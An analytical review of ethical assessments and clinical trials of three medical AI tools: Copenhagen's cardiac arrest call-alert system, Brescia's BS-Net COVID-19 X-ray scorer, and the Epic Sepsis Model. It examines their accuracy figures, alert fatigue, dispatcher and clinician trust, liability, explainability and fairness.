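The software uses a speech recognition model to turn the call audio into text. Every second, a classifier uses the text so far to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest. When the probability passes the alert threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher can act on it or ignore it. The system never displays a message that a call is *not* about an arrest.

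The use-case owner was a team at the emergency service led by the researcher Stig Nikolaj Blomberg. The team gave the assessors an example of how the estimated probability of cardiac arrest changes during a call. If the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious, the probability rises. If the caller then mentions blue lips, it rises again and the alert goes off.

An earlier version also used background sounds. Agonal breathing is a strong sign of cardiac arrest, and a caller's phone sometimes picks it up. But passing buses and chairs scraping on the floor sound similar and set off many false alerts. To avoid these, the owner and Corti made the final version use only the words of the caller and the dispatcher, even though this meant losing a good indicator in some calls.

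The owner made a second choice in the opposite direction, preferring high sensitivity to high specificity because a missed arrest does more harm than an unnecessary ambulance. The assessors found no justification for the particular balance between sensitivity and specificity. They also could not examine the model, because its details belong to Corti and they had no contact with the company.

### The 2019 study on recorded calls

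Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, tested the model on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014. They used a national registry to identify the arrests and excluded any that ambulance staff witnessed or in which someone had started resuscitation before calling, leaving 918 arrests. They trained and tested the model on different parts of the same year's recordings.

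The model flagged 772 of the 918 arrests, a sensitivity of 84.1%. The dispatchers had recognised 665, or about 72%. The model was also faster, with a median of 44 seconds against 54. However, its PPV was only 20.9%, compared with 33.0% for the dispatchers. The number of false alerts follows from these figures:

$$\frac{772}{0.209} - 772 \approx 2{,}900$$

That is about eight false alerts a day across the centre. The specificity of 97.3% gives the same total, since 2.7% of the 107,689 calls without an arrest is about 2,900. Blomberg and colleagues did not regard the low PPV as a critical failure, because an alert could simply prompt the dispatcher to ask again about breathing and consciousness.

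The sensitivity of 84.1% overstates how much the model could help. Dispatchers had also recognised 655 (about 85%) of the 772 arrests it flagged. Among the arrests that dispatchers had missed, where an alert could make the most difference, its sensitivity was only 44.5%. The researchers also based the 84.1% on the model's output at the end of each recording. By then the text might include the dispatcher's instructions for chest compressions, which would make the arrest much easier to detect. Those instructions can explain only part of the model's sensitivity, because it typically flagged an arrest before the dispatcher had recognised it.

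### The 2021 randomised trial

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) then tested the same model on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The model flagged a suspected arrest in 5,242 eligible calls, and a computer randomly assigned each call to have the alert shown to the dispatcher or withheld. The researchers later excluded the false alerts and some other calls, such as repeat calls about the same patient, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

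Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. They started instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with a visible alert and 61.9% of calls without one. Neither difference was statistically significant. Dispatchers took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups.

The model itself performed almost exactly as it had on the recordings:

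| | Model, 2014 recordings | Dispatchers, 2014 | Model, live calls | Dispatchers, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| PPV | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The dispatchers' PPV is much higher in the second study. For the 2014 calls, the researchers had counted dispatchers' false suspicions by searching the call logs for words such as "lifeless", which may have overcounted them.

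All the figures for live calls exclude periods when the system was not running. Because the servers were too small, the model processed only 74.7% of incoming calls. Downtime affected arrests and other calls equally, so the system would have flagged about 64% of all arrests in the period (85.0% × 74.7%), fewer than the dispatchers recognised without it. A dispatcher who had come to rely on the alerts would have been worse off during downtime.

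The research ethics committee waived the need for approval. The researchers registered the trial in August 2019, almost a year after it started. Late registration makes it harder to check whether researchers changed their outcome measures during the trial, though here the main result was unfavourable to the system.

### Why the alerts made so little difference

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. The Z-Inspection team suggested possible reasons, including fatigue, distrust and the design of the alert. But the trial's figures suggest a simpler reason, that there was little left to improve.

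The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers recognised 90.5% of arrests without a visible alert, so an improvement of that size was impossible. That rate was high because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers tend to recognise those anyway. Without alerts, dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the alert group, and with alerts they missed 22. The alerts may therefore have helped in about eight cases, or they may have made no difference.

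A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition is −1.6 to 6.8 percentage points, so the trial does not rule out a useful gain. If the true gain were the observed 2.6 points, a trial would need about 1,700 arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which would take around seven years at the rate of this trial.

The explanation that the assessors discuss most is alert fatigue, but dispatchers saw only 2,581 alerts in 16 months. That is about 40 each, or one every 12 days, far below the alert burden in many hospitals. But 82% of the alerts were false, and only about one in 85 concerned an arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise have missed, so someone could learn to disregard them without being tired of them. The assessors write that "such low sensitivity might lead to alert fatigue", but the model's sensitivity was high, and they evidently meant its PPV.

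Distrust is more plausible than fatigue, and it would have been reasonable, since dispatchers were correct 56% of the time when they suspected an arrest, compared with 18% for alerts. The assessors wondered whether the service had introduced the system as a way of catching mistakes, which might have made dispatchers defensive. Nobody seems to have asked the dispatchers systematically. Fatigue should grow over time, while distrust can be present from the first alert, so comparing early and late months could in principle distinguish them. But this trial was too small, with about 30 relevant calls in the alert group.

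The design of the alert may also have mattered. It was conspicuous but did not otherwise interrupt the dispatcher's work, and the assessors asked whether a sound would have conveyed more urgency. On average, dispatchers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, or 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden. The small difference could mean that dispatchers overlooked the alert, ignored it or wanted to hear more before deciding. Testing different versions of the alert in simulated calls could show which of these happened.

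The assessors also speculated that the alert worked badly because dispatchers had helped design it, perhaps in a way that put little pressure on themselves. There is no evidence for this, and elsewhere in the same report they state that dispatchers "were not involved in the system design". Both statements could be true if dispatchers worked on the display without influencing the model, but the assessors do not make this distinction.

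Blomberg presented the system at four staff meetings, with an hour of training at each, and was available to answer questions during a pilot month. Blomberg and colleagues later wrote that they should have provided more education, but the trial did not compare different amounts of training, so whether more would have helped is a guess. The instructions may also have been unclear. According to the assessors, a dispatcher who saw an alert had to repeat the questions about consciousness and breathing. According to the trial's account, a dispatcher who accepted an alert had to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately. The two accounts are compatible only if the questions came first, and a dispatcher who always asked them would lose some of the time gained from the alert.

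If dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, about 28 for each additional arrest. The total number of ambulances sent would have risen by 2.7%. There were 4,283 false alerts, but in almost two-thirds of them the dispatcher had sent the full cardiac arrest response anyway, presumably because the patient sounded seriously ill. Whether one more recognised arrest justifies sending 28 more ambulances depends on how many are free and who else is waiting for one.

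### The ten issues and nine tensions

About 30 people took part in the general meetings of the Z-Inspection assessment. They then split into four working groups, on ethics, law and healthcare, healthcare, and machine learning. They had an anonymised dataset from the trial, without audio, and used it to reproduce the trial's results. The consolidated list has ten issues:

| | Issue | Requirement in the EU guidelines |
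|---|---|---|
| E1 | It is unclear whether the system advises or directs the dispatcher | Human agency and oversight |
| E2 | It is unclear who can see data that identify callers and patients | Privacy and data governance |
| E3 | Only dispatchers gave consent to the trial | Human agency and oversight |
| E4 | The training data may lack variety in language, accent and voice | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
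| E5 | False alerts may take ambulances away from other patients | Technical robustness and safety |
| E6 | The system does not explain its alerts | Transparency |
| E7 | The model may be vulnerable to cyberattacks | Technical robustness and safety |
| E8 | It is unclear what the system adds | Societal and environmental well-being |
| E9 | The studies did not include a diverse group of patients or dispatchers | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
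| E10 | It is unclear whether the system is a medical device and who checked its safety | Technical robustness and safety |

These issues differ a lot in weight. E7, for example, would apply to almost any software. E8 is the most serious, because the service put the system into production before the results of a trial came out, and the trial found no significant benefit. The assessors ask how much improvement an AI system should bring before anyone deploys it, but do not suggest an answer.

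E9 is hard to reconcile with the trial, which considered every emergency call in a region of 1.8 million people and included all the dispatchers. However, the trial did not break down its results by group. E3 has more substance. A patient in cardiac arrest cannot consent, but the assessors point out that comparable studies in the United States and the United Kingdom often use community consultation or ask for consent afterwards. Callers also did not know that software was analysing what they said.

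The assessors listed nine tensions. They classed eight as true dilemmas, the category that requires the least of an owner, and only one, consent from callers and patients, as a dilemma in practice. The eight include the tension between fairness and accuracy, which the assessors attribute to biased training data. They recommend more varied data, which could reduce that bias, so this tension is also a dilemma in practice.

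The most consequential tension is between the dispatcher's autonomy and the system's accuracy. Some assessors argued that if the model is more sensitive than the dispatchers, letting them ignore its alerts will lead to deaths. This assumes that the extra ambulances would not delay help for other patients, a risk the assessors themselves raise under E5. The argument also leaves out an option between obeying the alert and ignoring it. Dispatchers could be required to ask again about breathing and consciousness after every alert, and then decide. This would take a few seconds and leave the decision with the person speaking to the caller.

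### Callers who speak little Danish

When somebody calls in English, the speech recognition model searches the audio for Danish words. The assessors learned in a workshop that the system missed more arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect. It still worked in many other calls with foreign speech, and nobody could explain why it failed in some calls and not in others. Dispatchers can often switch to English or German when necessary.

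The report gives no figures for any of this, and it appears to contradict itself on the training data. The assessors write that Corti trained the system only on Danish data, but also that Swedish and English speakers were "well represented". Both could be true if the calls came from Denmark but some callers spoke other languages. A hospital or emergency service using the findings would need to know which groups the training data covered.

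To measure the gap, the service would have to record the language of each call for several years or share data with other regions. If one caller in 20 speaks little Danish, a year with 1,000 arrests would include about 50 such calls, and an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

A missed alert does not directly harm anyone, because the dispatcher handles the call as she would have without the system. But if dispatchers began to treat the absence of an alert as evidence against cardiac arrest, they would make more errors with callers whose speech the model recognizes least accurately. The trial shows no sign that dispatchers relied on the system this much, but the risk would grow if training increased their trust in it. Even without such errors, any benefit would go mainly to people who speak standard Danish.

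The assessors also suspected a bias towards older men, who are the most common cardiac arrest patients. In the 2019 study by Blomberg and colleagues, the model flagged 473 of 555 arrests in men (85%) and 268 of 321 in women (83%), which gives little support for a difference between the sexes.

Another finding from the workshop shows why it matters to compare the system with dispatchers. In the 2014 recordings, the system flagged 87% of arrests when the caller was at the patient's side. It flagged only 43% when the caller could not reach the patient, but dispatchers recognised just 25% of arrests in those calls. For callers with little Danish, the assessors expected dispatchers to do better than the system, since many dispatchers can speak another language and the system cannot.

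### Who answers for an ignored alert

If a dispatcher ignores an alert and the patient turns out to have been in cardiac arrest, the system will have stored the time of the alert. In discussing alert fatigue, the assessors write that the dispatcher "is always ultimately liable" and will have to justify the decision. In their legal discussion, however, they say that the emergency service, the manufacturer, the hospital and staff, and possibly even the caller might be liable. They did not examine Danish liability law, so their statement that the dispatcher is always liable is too definite.

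A family that wanted to prove the system defective would need details of the model that only Corti has. The dispatcher's decision is much easier to investigate, because the call and the alert are both recorded. The dispatcher could therefore be blamed even if the real fault was a badly chosen threshold or poor training.

This also affects how dispatchers behave. A dispatcher who ignores a correct alert could be investigated, while one who follows a false alert sends an unneeded ambulance, which nobody is likely to question. The assessors feared that dispatchers would find it easier to accept alerts than to justify rejecting them, and would lose some of their skill over time. The trial suggests otherwise, since dispatchers barely reacted to the alerts, but they were research subjects and may have worried less about blame than they would in routine use.

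Dispatchers don't seem to need to understand how the model works to justify ignoring it, although the assessors suggest they would. "The patient was talking to the caller" is a good reason to ignore an alert, whatever caused it. The service could tell dispatchers which questions to ask after an alert and treat the answers as sufficient justification. It would still be responsible for the threshold, the training and servers that can handle the calls.

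The report discusses accountability at length, but none of the ten issues on the final list comes under that requirement. E1 mentions in passing that dispatchers may have to justify a decision that goes against the system. Otherwise, the working groups lost the topic of responsibility when they merged their lists.

### Whether the alert needs an explanation

The alert does not show which words caused it. The assessors thought this might have contributed to distrust, and recommended adding explanations. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Julia Amann and colleagues examined the arguments for and against explanations on three levels: what is technically possible, how people would use an explanation, and what role the system has in the decision. They concluded that there is no general answer and that each system needs its own assessment.

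Explanations could help the dispatcher, who has to judge alerts that are usually false. If the screen showed the phrases that had raised the probability, she could see whether they really suggested an arrest and spot errors in the transcription. If a caller spoke little Danish and the transcript was nonsense, she would know at once that the system was useless for that call. Displaying the transcript might therefore do more for fairness than a general warning in a training session.

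However, the dispatcher has very little time to read an explanation and has heard the same words herself. Reading one could use up much of the model's average lead of 20 seconds. The assessors suggest SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Its approximation of what the model did can look convincing even if the alert is wrong. Many effective medical tools also lack a full explanation, and doctors rely on them because trials have shown that they work. This last argument is weak for the Copenhagen system, because its accuracy is well established but its benefit to patients is not.

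Much of the disagreement about explanations depends on what the dispatcher is supposed to do with an alert. If she must send an ambulance every time, an explanation will not change her decision and would mainly help engineers and auditors. If she is free to weigh the alert, she needs some basis for doing so. Issue E1 shows that the owner had never decided between the two, so the disagreement could not be resolved. If a rule had her repeat two questions after every alert, the explanation would matter less, because the answers would be better evidence than the model's reasons.

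More recent evidence is consistent with this. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a 2026 interview study, some clinicians thought explanations were less necessary for simple decisions and more necessary for junior staff. Several said that a plausible explanation could make them reconsider their own view. That would help when an alert is right, but with a PPV of 18%, most alerts would be wrong. The clinicians were giving opinions about hospital tools, and the study did not observe anyone handling emergency calls. Nobody appears to have tested explanations with dispatchers. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the Copenhagen system as its example of a tool that doesn't explain its alerts.

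### The five recommendations

The assessors gave the owner a preliminary list:

1. Help dispatchers to understand the predictions, for example with SHAP.
2. Train the model on more representative data, or tell dispatchers when not to use it.
3. Involve patients and callers in redesigning the system.
4. Study how the dispatchers' questions affect the model's accuracy.
5. Ask the Danish authorities whether the system needs certification as a medical device.

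The fourth is the most original. The model relies on what is said in the call, so it has less evidence when a dispatcher forgets to ask about breathing. In the 2019 study, dispatchers had asked about consciousness in 96% of the arrests they recognised, but in 87% of those that only the model flagged. Better questions might improve recognition with or without the software, and would be cheap to test.

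The second gives the owner a practical choice, since adding a warning for calls in other languages would take much less work than building a new model. The fifth concerns the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. The owner should have settled this matter before deployment. The system had no CE mark, and the assessors expected it to need one under the new EU rules on medical devices that applied from May 2021.

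The first is poorly supported. The assessors mention tone of voice and breath sounds as an example of what an explanation might show, but the final version of the model uses neither. They also write that the trial "showed an important lack of trust" that affected its outcome. But the trial did not measure trust, and earlier in the report the assessors had presented distrust as a hypothesis still to be verified.

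In all five recommendations, the assessors assumed that the system would remain in use, even though they knew that the trial had found no significant benefit and had raised the question of utility themselves. The service could have run the model in silent mode while testing a better alert, or set a date by which the system had to show a benefit.

### The missing final assessment and the system's later use

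The 2021 report covered the scenarios, the issues and the mapping. The assessors planned a second paper to verify the owner's claims and publish final results, but it does not appear to have come out. When Vetter and colleagues looked back on the case in 2023, they cited only the 2019 study, the preliminary report and the paper on explainability. There is also no public account of whether the owner carried out any of the recommendations.

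Region Hovedstaden continued to promote the system in its 2021 catalogue of AI projects, *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn*. The entry is headlined "Artificial intelligence saves more lives" (in Danish) and describes the system as permanent decision support. In it, Freddy Lippert, the director of the emergency service and a co-author of both studies, says that staff recognise at best 75% of arrests and that with the AI they can recognise 10% more. The claimed gain reflects the model's sensitivity when it works alone. The entry refers to results in international journals but omits that the alerts had not significantly improved recognition. Lippert also says that the service was already working on similar tools for strokes, heart attacks and COVID-19.

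It is unclear whether dispatchers in Copenhagen still use the system. The Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry's annual report for 2023, on sundhed.dk, names AI, video and better feedback as possible ways to improve recognition of cardiac arrest in emergency calls. This suggests that the problem was far from solved, but the registry covers the whole country, so the report does not show that Copenhagen had stopped using its system.

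Corti also took the technology abroad. The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) announced trials in four other European cities, in partnership with the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). Staff of EENA and Corti wrote EENA's project report, *Detecting Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Using Artificial Intelligence*, so it is not an independent evaluation. A 2024 review, *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine*, still called commercial systems of this kind investigational. Research has moved slowly since then. The 2026 systematic review *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* includes only three studies on recognising cardiac arrest and organising the emergency response.

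## A Brescia system that scores lung damage in COVID-19 X-rays

BS-Net is software that estimates from a chest X-ray how badly COVID-19 has damaged a patient's lungs. Engineers and radiologists in Brescia built it in spring 2020, when COVID-19 patients were filling the city's public hospital, Spedali Civili. It suggests a score, which a radiologist can accept, change or ignore. Unlike the Copenhagen system, it does not alert anyone.

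### From the X-ray to the score

Radiologists at Spedali Civili introduced the Brixia score in March 2020, before the software existed, so that doctors could follow a patient from one X-ray to the next even when different radiologists had read them. The radiologist divides each lung into three zones and scores each zone from 0 (no abnormality) to 3. The score rises as the damage spreads from the tissue around the air sacs to the air sacs themselves. The six zone scores add up to a total between 0 and 18. During the first peak, the hospital made the score compulsory for every COVID-19 X-ray.

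BS-Net first finds the outline of the lungs, then rotates, shifts and zooms the image to a standard position. It extracts visual features from each of the six zones and estimates how likely each of the four possible scores is. In *BS-Net*, Signoroni, Savardi and colleagues (2020) report training these parts separately before training them together. For finding and aligning the lungs, they used about 1,000 X-rays from older public collections. For the scoring, they used all 4,703 X-rays that the hospital took of COVID-19 patients in triage and intensive care during one month. The labels were the scores that about 50 radiologists had written in the patients' reports during the worst weeks of the epidemic.

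BS-Net also draws a map of the areas that influenced each score. It makes the map by blanking out small patches of the image one at a time and recording how the prediction changes.

### Agreement with radiologists

There is no true Brixia score to compare with, because two competent radiologists can score the same X-ray differently. The researchers therefore asked four more radiologists to score 150 of the test images, and combined all five scores into a consensus by majority, with seniority deciding ties. They also tested a simpler version of BS-Net on 192 public X-rays from hospitals around the world, which a senior radiologist and a trainee had scored. The average errors were:

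| Comparison | Images | Per zone (0–3) | Total (0–18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BS-Net and the original report | 150 from Brescia | 0.45 | 1.85 |
| BS-Net and the consensus | 150 from Brescia | 0.42 | 1.79 |
| Two radiologists, average of all pairs | 150 from Brescia | 0.53 | 2.59 |
| BS-Net and the senior radiologist | 192 public | 0.52 | 2.21 |
| Trainee and the senior radiologist | 192 public | 0.41 | 1.97 |

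Signoroni and colleagues conclude that BS-Net outperforms single radiologists, but their comparison favours the software. They compare the difference between BS-Net's scores and a consensus with the difference between two radiologists' scores. Radiologists deviate from the typical score in different ways, so two of them will usually differ more from each other than either does from the consensus. A model trained on the scores of 50 people learns roughly what score the typical radiologist would give, so it can agree with any one of them better than a colleague does without detecting anything in the X-ray that they miss. A fairer test would have compared each radiologist with the consensus of the others.

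On the public images, the trainee, who had two years of experience, came closer to the senior radiologist than BS-Net did. These images were a hard test because some were screenshots or had low resolution. After BS-Net was trained further on some of them, its error per zone on the rest fell to 0.47, which was still higher than the trainee's.

Radiologists told the researchers that an error of up to 2 points in the total score was acceptable. BS-Net's average error on the Brescia images was just within this limit, but the errors varied enough that some must have exceeded it.

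### How the hospital used it

The hospital began using BS-Net experimentally in December 2020. The system processed each COVID-19 X-ray in under a minute, and radiologists could open a form that showed its scores, its confidence in them and the map. At first they could see the output only after saving their own report. They asked for earlier access because it suited their workflow, and the hospital agreed.

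By mid-April 2021 BS-Net had scored more than 19,000 images, but radiologists had used the form for only a fraction of them. The overload of the first peak had not returned, and the score was no longer compulsory. The software kept running in the background, and a dashboard raised an alarm if it failed or if the pattern of scores looked abnormal. Such an alarm can detect a sudden change, but someone would have to compare BS-Net's scores with radiologists' to notice a loss of accuracy that left the overall pattern the same.

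The maps also had limited use in routine work. A senior radiologist told the developers that reading an X-ray takes a few seconds and that an experienced doctor was unlikely to consult a map each time. The radiologist thought the maps were more useful for difficult cases and for teaching.

### The five most important issues

Allahabadi, Amann and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19*, report the Z-Inspection. They put the team at over 50 experts, while Vetter and colleagues later wrote "over 40". The experts split into parallel working groups, the largest with 21 technical specialists and 15 doctors from various fields. Three radiologists from outside the hospital formed another. BS-Net's developers co-wrote the paper. The groups found more than 50 issues, from which the team selected five as the most important:

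| Issue | Groups that raised it | Requirements in the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has proved a clinical benefit | Doctors; healthcare ethics | Technical robustness and safety |
| Protection of patients' data is uncertain | Social science; healthcare ethics; ethics; technical; legal | Privacy and data governance; transparency |
| The system lacks transparency | Radiologists; doctors; technical | Technical robustness and safety; transparency |
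| The score may bias radiologists | Radiologists; technical; ethics; social science; legal | Human agency and oversight; accountability |
| The dataset is small and unrepresentative | Doctors; technical; ethics | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; technical robustness and safety |

The doctors gave the strongest reasons to doubt the clinical benefit. The score measures how opaque the lungs look, which often does not affect treatment. Fluid in the lungs raises the score but needs different treatment from COVID-19 pneumonia. A collapsed lung, which can be an emergency, does not raise it, so a low score could lead a busy clinician to put off looking at the X-ray. These objections are to the Brixia score itself and would still apply if BS-Net were perfectly accurate.

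The change that the radiologists had requested raised the concern about bias, because someone who sees a suggested score before studying the X-ray may stay close to it. This effect is called anchoring, and the developers were still investigating whether it occurred. If it did, it would also distort monitoring, because agreement between the radiologist and the software would no longer be evidence that either was right.

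Allahabadi and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in the system's performance between the sexes or between age groups, although Vetter and colleagues cite this assessment as one that identified differences across groups of patients. Such differences were still a risk, as the training data contained more men than women, many older people and almost no children. The hospital had not recorded ethnicity, so nobody could test for differences between ethnic groups. Most images also came from three of the hospital's nine types of X-ray machine, and the hospital had no control over manufacturers' software updates, which could change the images.

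Patients had not given informed consent for the use of their X-rays in training. The ethics committee and the regional government had relaxed the data protection requirements, and the assessors could not establish whether this waiver had ended. They also did not know whether patients were told that AI might help to read their X-rays. They write in one place that the hospital's IT department guaranteed safe anonymisation, but in another that the data may only have been pseudonymised, which means someone could link the images back to patients. EU data protection law still covers pseudonymised data.

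### One problem under different requirements

The working groups often put similar problems under different requirements. Vetter and colleagues' example of mapping, an X-ray score that is hard to trace, came from this assessment. Its mapping included human agency and oversight, but the mapping of the transparency issue in the list of five does not. The issue's description has also changed, and now concerns what the score leaves out, such as the patient's history, and whether patients know about the AI.

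Both mappings are reasonable. A radiologist will find it harder to overrule a score they cannot trace, which is a matter of human oversight, while a score that depends on how deeply the patient breathed in is a matter of robustness. The first problem calls for a better explanation and the second for more consistent imaging, and an owner who read only the final list could miss one of these remedies.

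The healthcare ethics group needed three meetings to map its issues to the framework, and its members found that discussing the requirements changed how they understood the problems. To that extent, the open vocabulary was no longer independent of the guidelines by the time the groups had finished.

### Sorting 58 issues with language-processing software

Seven experts from the various groups had to merge the lists. They first sorted the issues by requirement, which worked badly because similar issues were under different headings. No one could keep all the issues in mind, so the team had no draft to discuss.

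Vetter, Tithi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Sentence Embeddings and Semantic Similarity for Seeking Consensus*, describe the tool they built to help. Their dataset had 58 issues from 51 experts in six groups. A language model turned the title and description of each issue into a list of 768 numbers (an embedding), so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. The similarity of two issues with embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

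$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning. The researchers then grouped the issues in two ways. One method compressed the 768 numbers to two and looked for dense clusters, which gave 12 groups. The other linked each issue to the one most similar to it and treated every connected set as a group, which gave 11. Groups from the two methods often had many issues in common but were seldom identical.

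Some issues ended up in the wrong group. For example, the first method grouped a suggestion to allow more outside access, which would make the system more transparent, with worries that too much access would harm data security and privacy. Another weakness of the second method is that it links every issue to another, so even a concern that only one expert noticed cannot stand alone.

The assessment used only the second method, and only to prepare the discussion. The seven experts then decided by consensus which issues belonged together, and could correct the software's mistakes. But they saw the software's groups first, so they risked the same anchoring that the assessors feared for radiologists. The researchers judged the groups by inspecting them themselves. No second team merged the same 58 issues independently, so it is unknown whether other experts would have arrived at the same five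 groups.

The final list is more reliable as a record of concerns than as a ranking. Technical specialists wrote 23 of the 58 issues, largely because there were so many of them on the team. The number of groups that raised an issue is also a poor measure of its importance, since only two groups raised the lack of proven clinical benefit.

### What the emergency explains

The data were narrow because the developers were working during the emergency of spring 2020, with one hospital, one month and one disease. The emergency also explains, though perhaps only in part, why they did not ask patients individually for consent. *Which role for chest x-ray score in predicting the outcome*, a study of patients admitted to the hospital in March and April 2020, has the same ethics approval number as BS-Net. According to that study, the board waived consent because the research used existing records,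 a common reason outside emergencies too.

The assessors accepted that a hospital may have to lower its standards in a pandemic, provided it does so openly and documents the changes. They also argued that a system meant for exhausted radiologists need not match rested ones, and that doing better than average could be enough. This would have been a good argument in March 2020, but by the deployment in December the extreme overload had passed, and it did not return in later waves. The relevant comparison was then with a radiologist under normal pressure, and the emergency no longer explained why there had been no clinical trial.

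### The recommendations

Allahabadi and colleagues made ten recommendations. The most important is a trial that compares the software alone, a radiologist alone and the two together, in which the combination must at least do better than the radiologist alone. Elsewhere in the paper they suggest that the combination need only do better than the software, which would not show that BS-Net adds anything to a radiologist's work. Even the stricter trial would measure only scoring, so the hospital would also need to study treatment decisions or outcomes to show a benefit for patients. They separately recommended a study of how the tool affects clinical decisions.

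The assessors also wanted radiologists to review the software's output only after writing their reports. This would undo the change the radiologists had asked for, and the assessors do not discuss how to persuade them. They also recommended more varied data from several hospitals, an external audit, a risk management plan before any expansion, consent policies that are ready before the next emergency, and consultation with a panel of patient representatives. The assessment team included patient representatives, but the assessment lacked the views of patients treated while BS-Net was in use.

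### Later use

Brescia has continued to use AI-supported scoring for teaching. *Upskilling or deskilling?* examines its role in training radiology residents there. The interface shows regional scores, confidence levels and a map, as BS-Net's does. Two papers by other researchers reuse the published images, but neither validates BS-Net in another hospital. *Vision Transformer-based Model for Severity Quantification of Lung Pneumonia* (2023) tests a different model on them, and *An open-source framework for end-to-end analysis of electronic health record data* uses the 192 public X-rays with their Brixia scores.

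*Prognostic Value of the Brixia Radiological Score in COVID-19 Patients*, a 2025 study from Romania, recommends giving patients with a total Brixia score above 5 priority for intensive care. The Brescia assessors had warned against using an unvalidated tool for decisions of this kind, and BS-Net's average error of nearly 2 points could easily put a patient on the wrong side of that threshold. No trial of BS-Net that measured patient outcomes appears to have been published. The assessors had postponed monitoring over time to a second stage of the assessment, which does not seem to have been published either.

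## The Epic Sepsis Model and its alert burden

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates which hospital patients are likely to develop sepsis. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* quotes University of Michigan researchers who could find no published independent validation of the model when they tested it in 2021. In their data, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases but set off alerts in almost a fifth of hospitalisations. The Epic model is a better case for studying alert fatigue than the Copenhagen one, where dispatchers saw alerts too seldom to tire of them.

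### How the model works and how it spread

The original version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression. Every 15 minutes, it calculates a score between 0 and 100 from a weighted combination of data in the patient's record, such as laboratory results and medication. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic used a billing code to label encounters as sepsis and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

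Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, objected that a model trained this way predicts whether and when clinicians will recognise sepsis, although they are known to miss cases. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, so a doctor who ordered them could raise the score and then receive an alert about an infection she was already treating.

Epic could offer the model inside its own record system, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used at the time. The Michigan researchers attributed the model's spread to this easy integration and to loose federal regulation. Singh compared Epic to the owner of an app store who also sells apps there, and thought Epic's models needed more scrutiny for that reason.

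Hospitals also had figures from the company that seemed to make a local test unnecessary. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Michigan had already licensed the model when Singh became chair of a machine learning committee there and noticed that nobody independent had checked it. Such a check requires skilled staff to collect months of scores and establish which patients had sepsis and when it began. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a journal editorial that urged health systems to support data scientists in this work, as they already support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients.

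### The 2021 validation

The Michigan researchers looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, as McKnight's Senior Living reported. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. The published percentages give roughly these numbers:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,080 | 6,920 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,820 | 31,530 |
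| Total | 2,552 | 35,900 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%, its PPV was 12% and its AUC was 0.63. Tech Brew's *Study* (2021) reported that the model identifies sepsis 63% of the time, which mistakes the AUC for sensitivity and makes the model look almost twice as sensitive as it was.

Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the study, 183 (7%) had an alert and had not received antibiotics within three hours of onset. About 40% of the 1,709 patients the model missed, or roughly 680, also went without timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged about 21% of the roughly 870 patients whose treatment was late. The 7% figure is often reported in a form that makes the model look worse. Pew Charitable Trusts, for example, describes the 183 patients as 7% of those whose antibiotics were late. These 183 are the patients an alert could have helped most, and there was one of them for every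 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that should come before real use. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

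The objection to the threshold is weak. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report that Michigan's own operations committee chose 6 for the hospital's alerts, and that Epic recommended a range of 5 to 8. The model missed two-thirds of the cases at 6, and a higher threshold would have missed more. The 183 patients are a better argument, since earlier treatment for even some of them would matter. But staff would have had to pick them out from almost 7,000 hospitalisations with alerts, and some of the alerts may have come too late.

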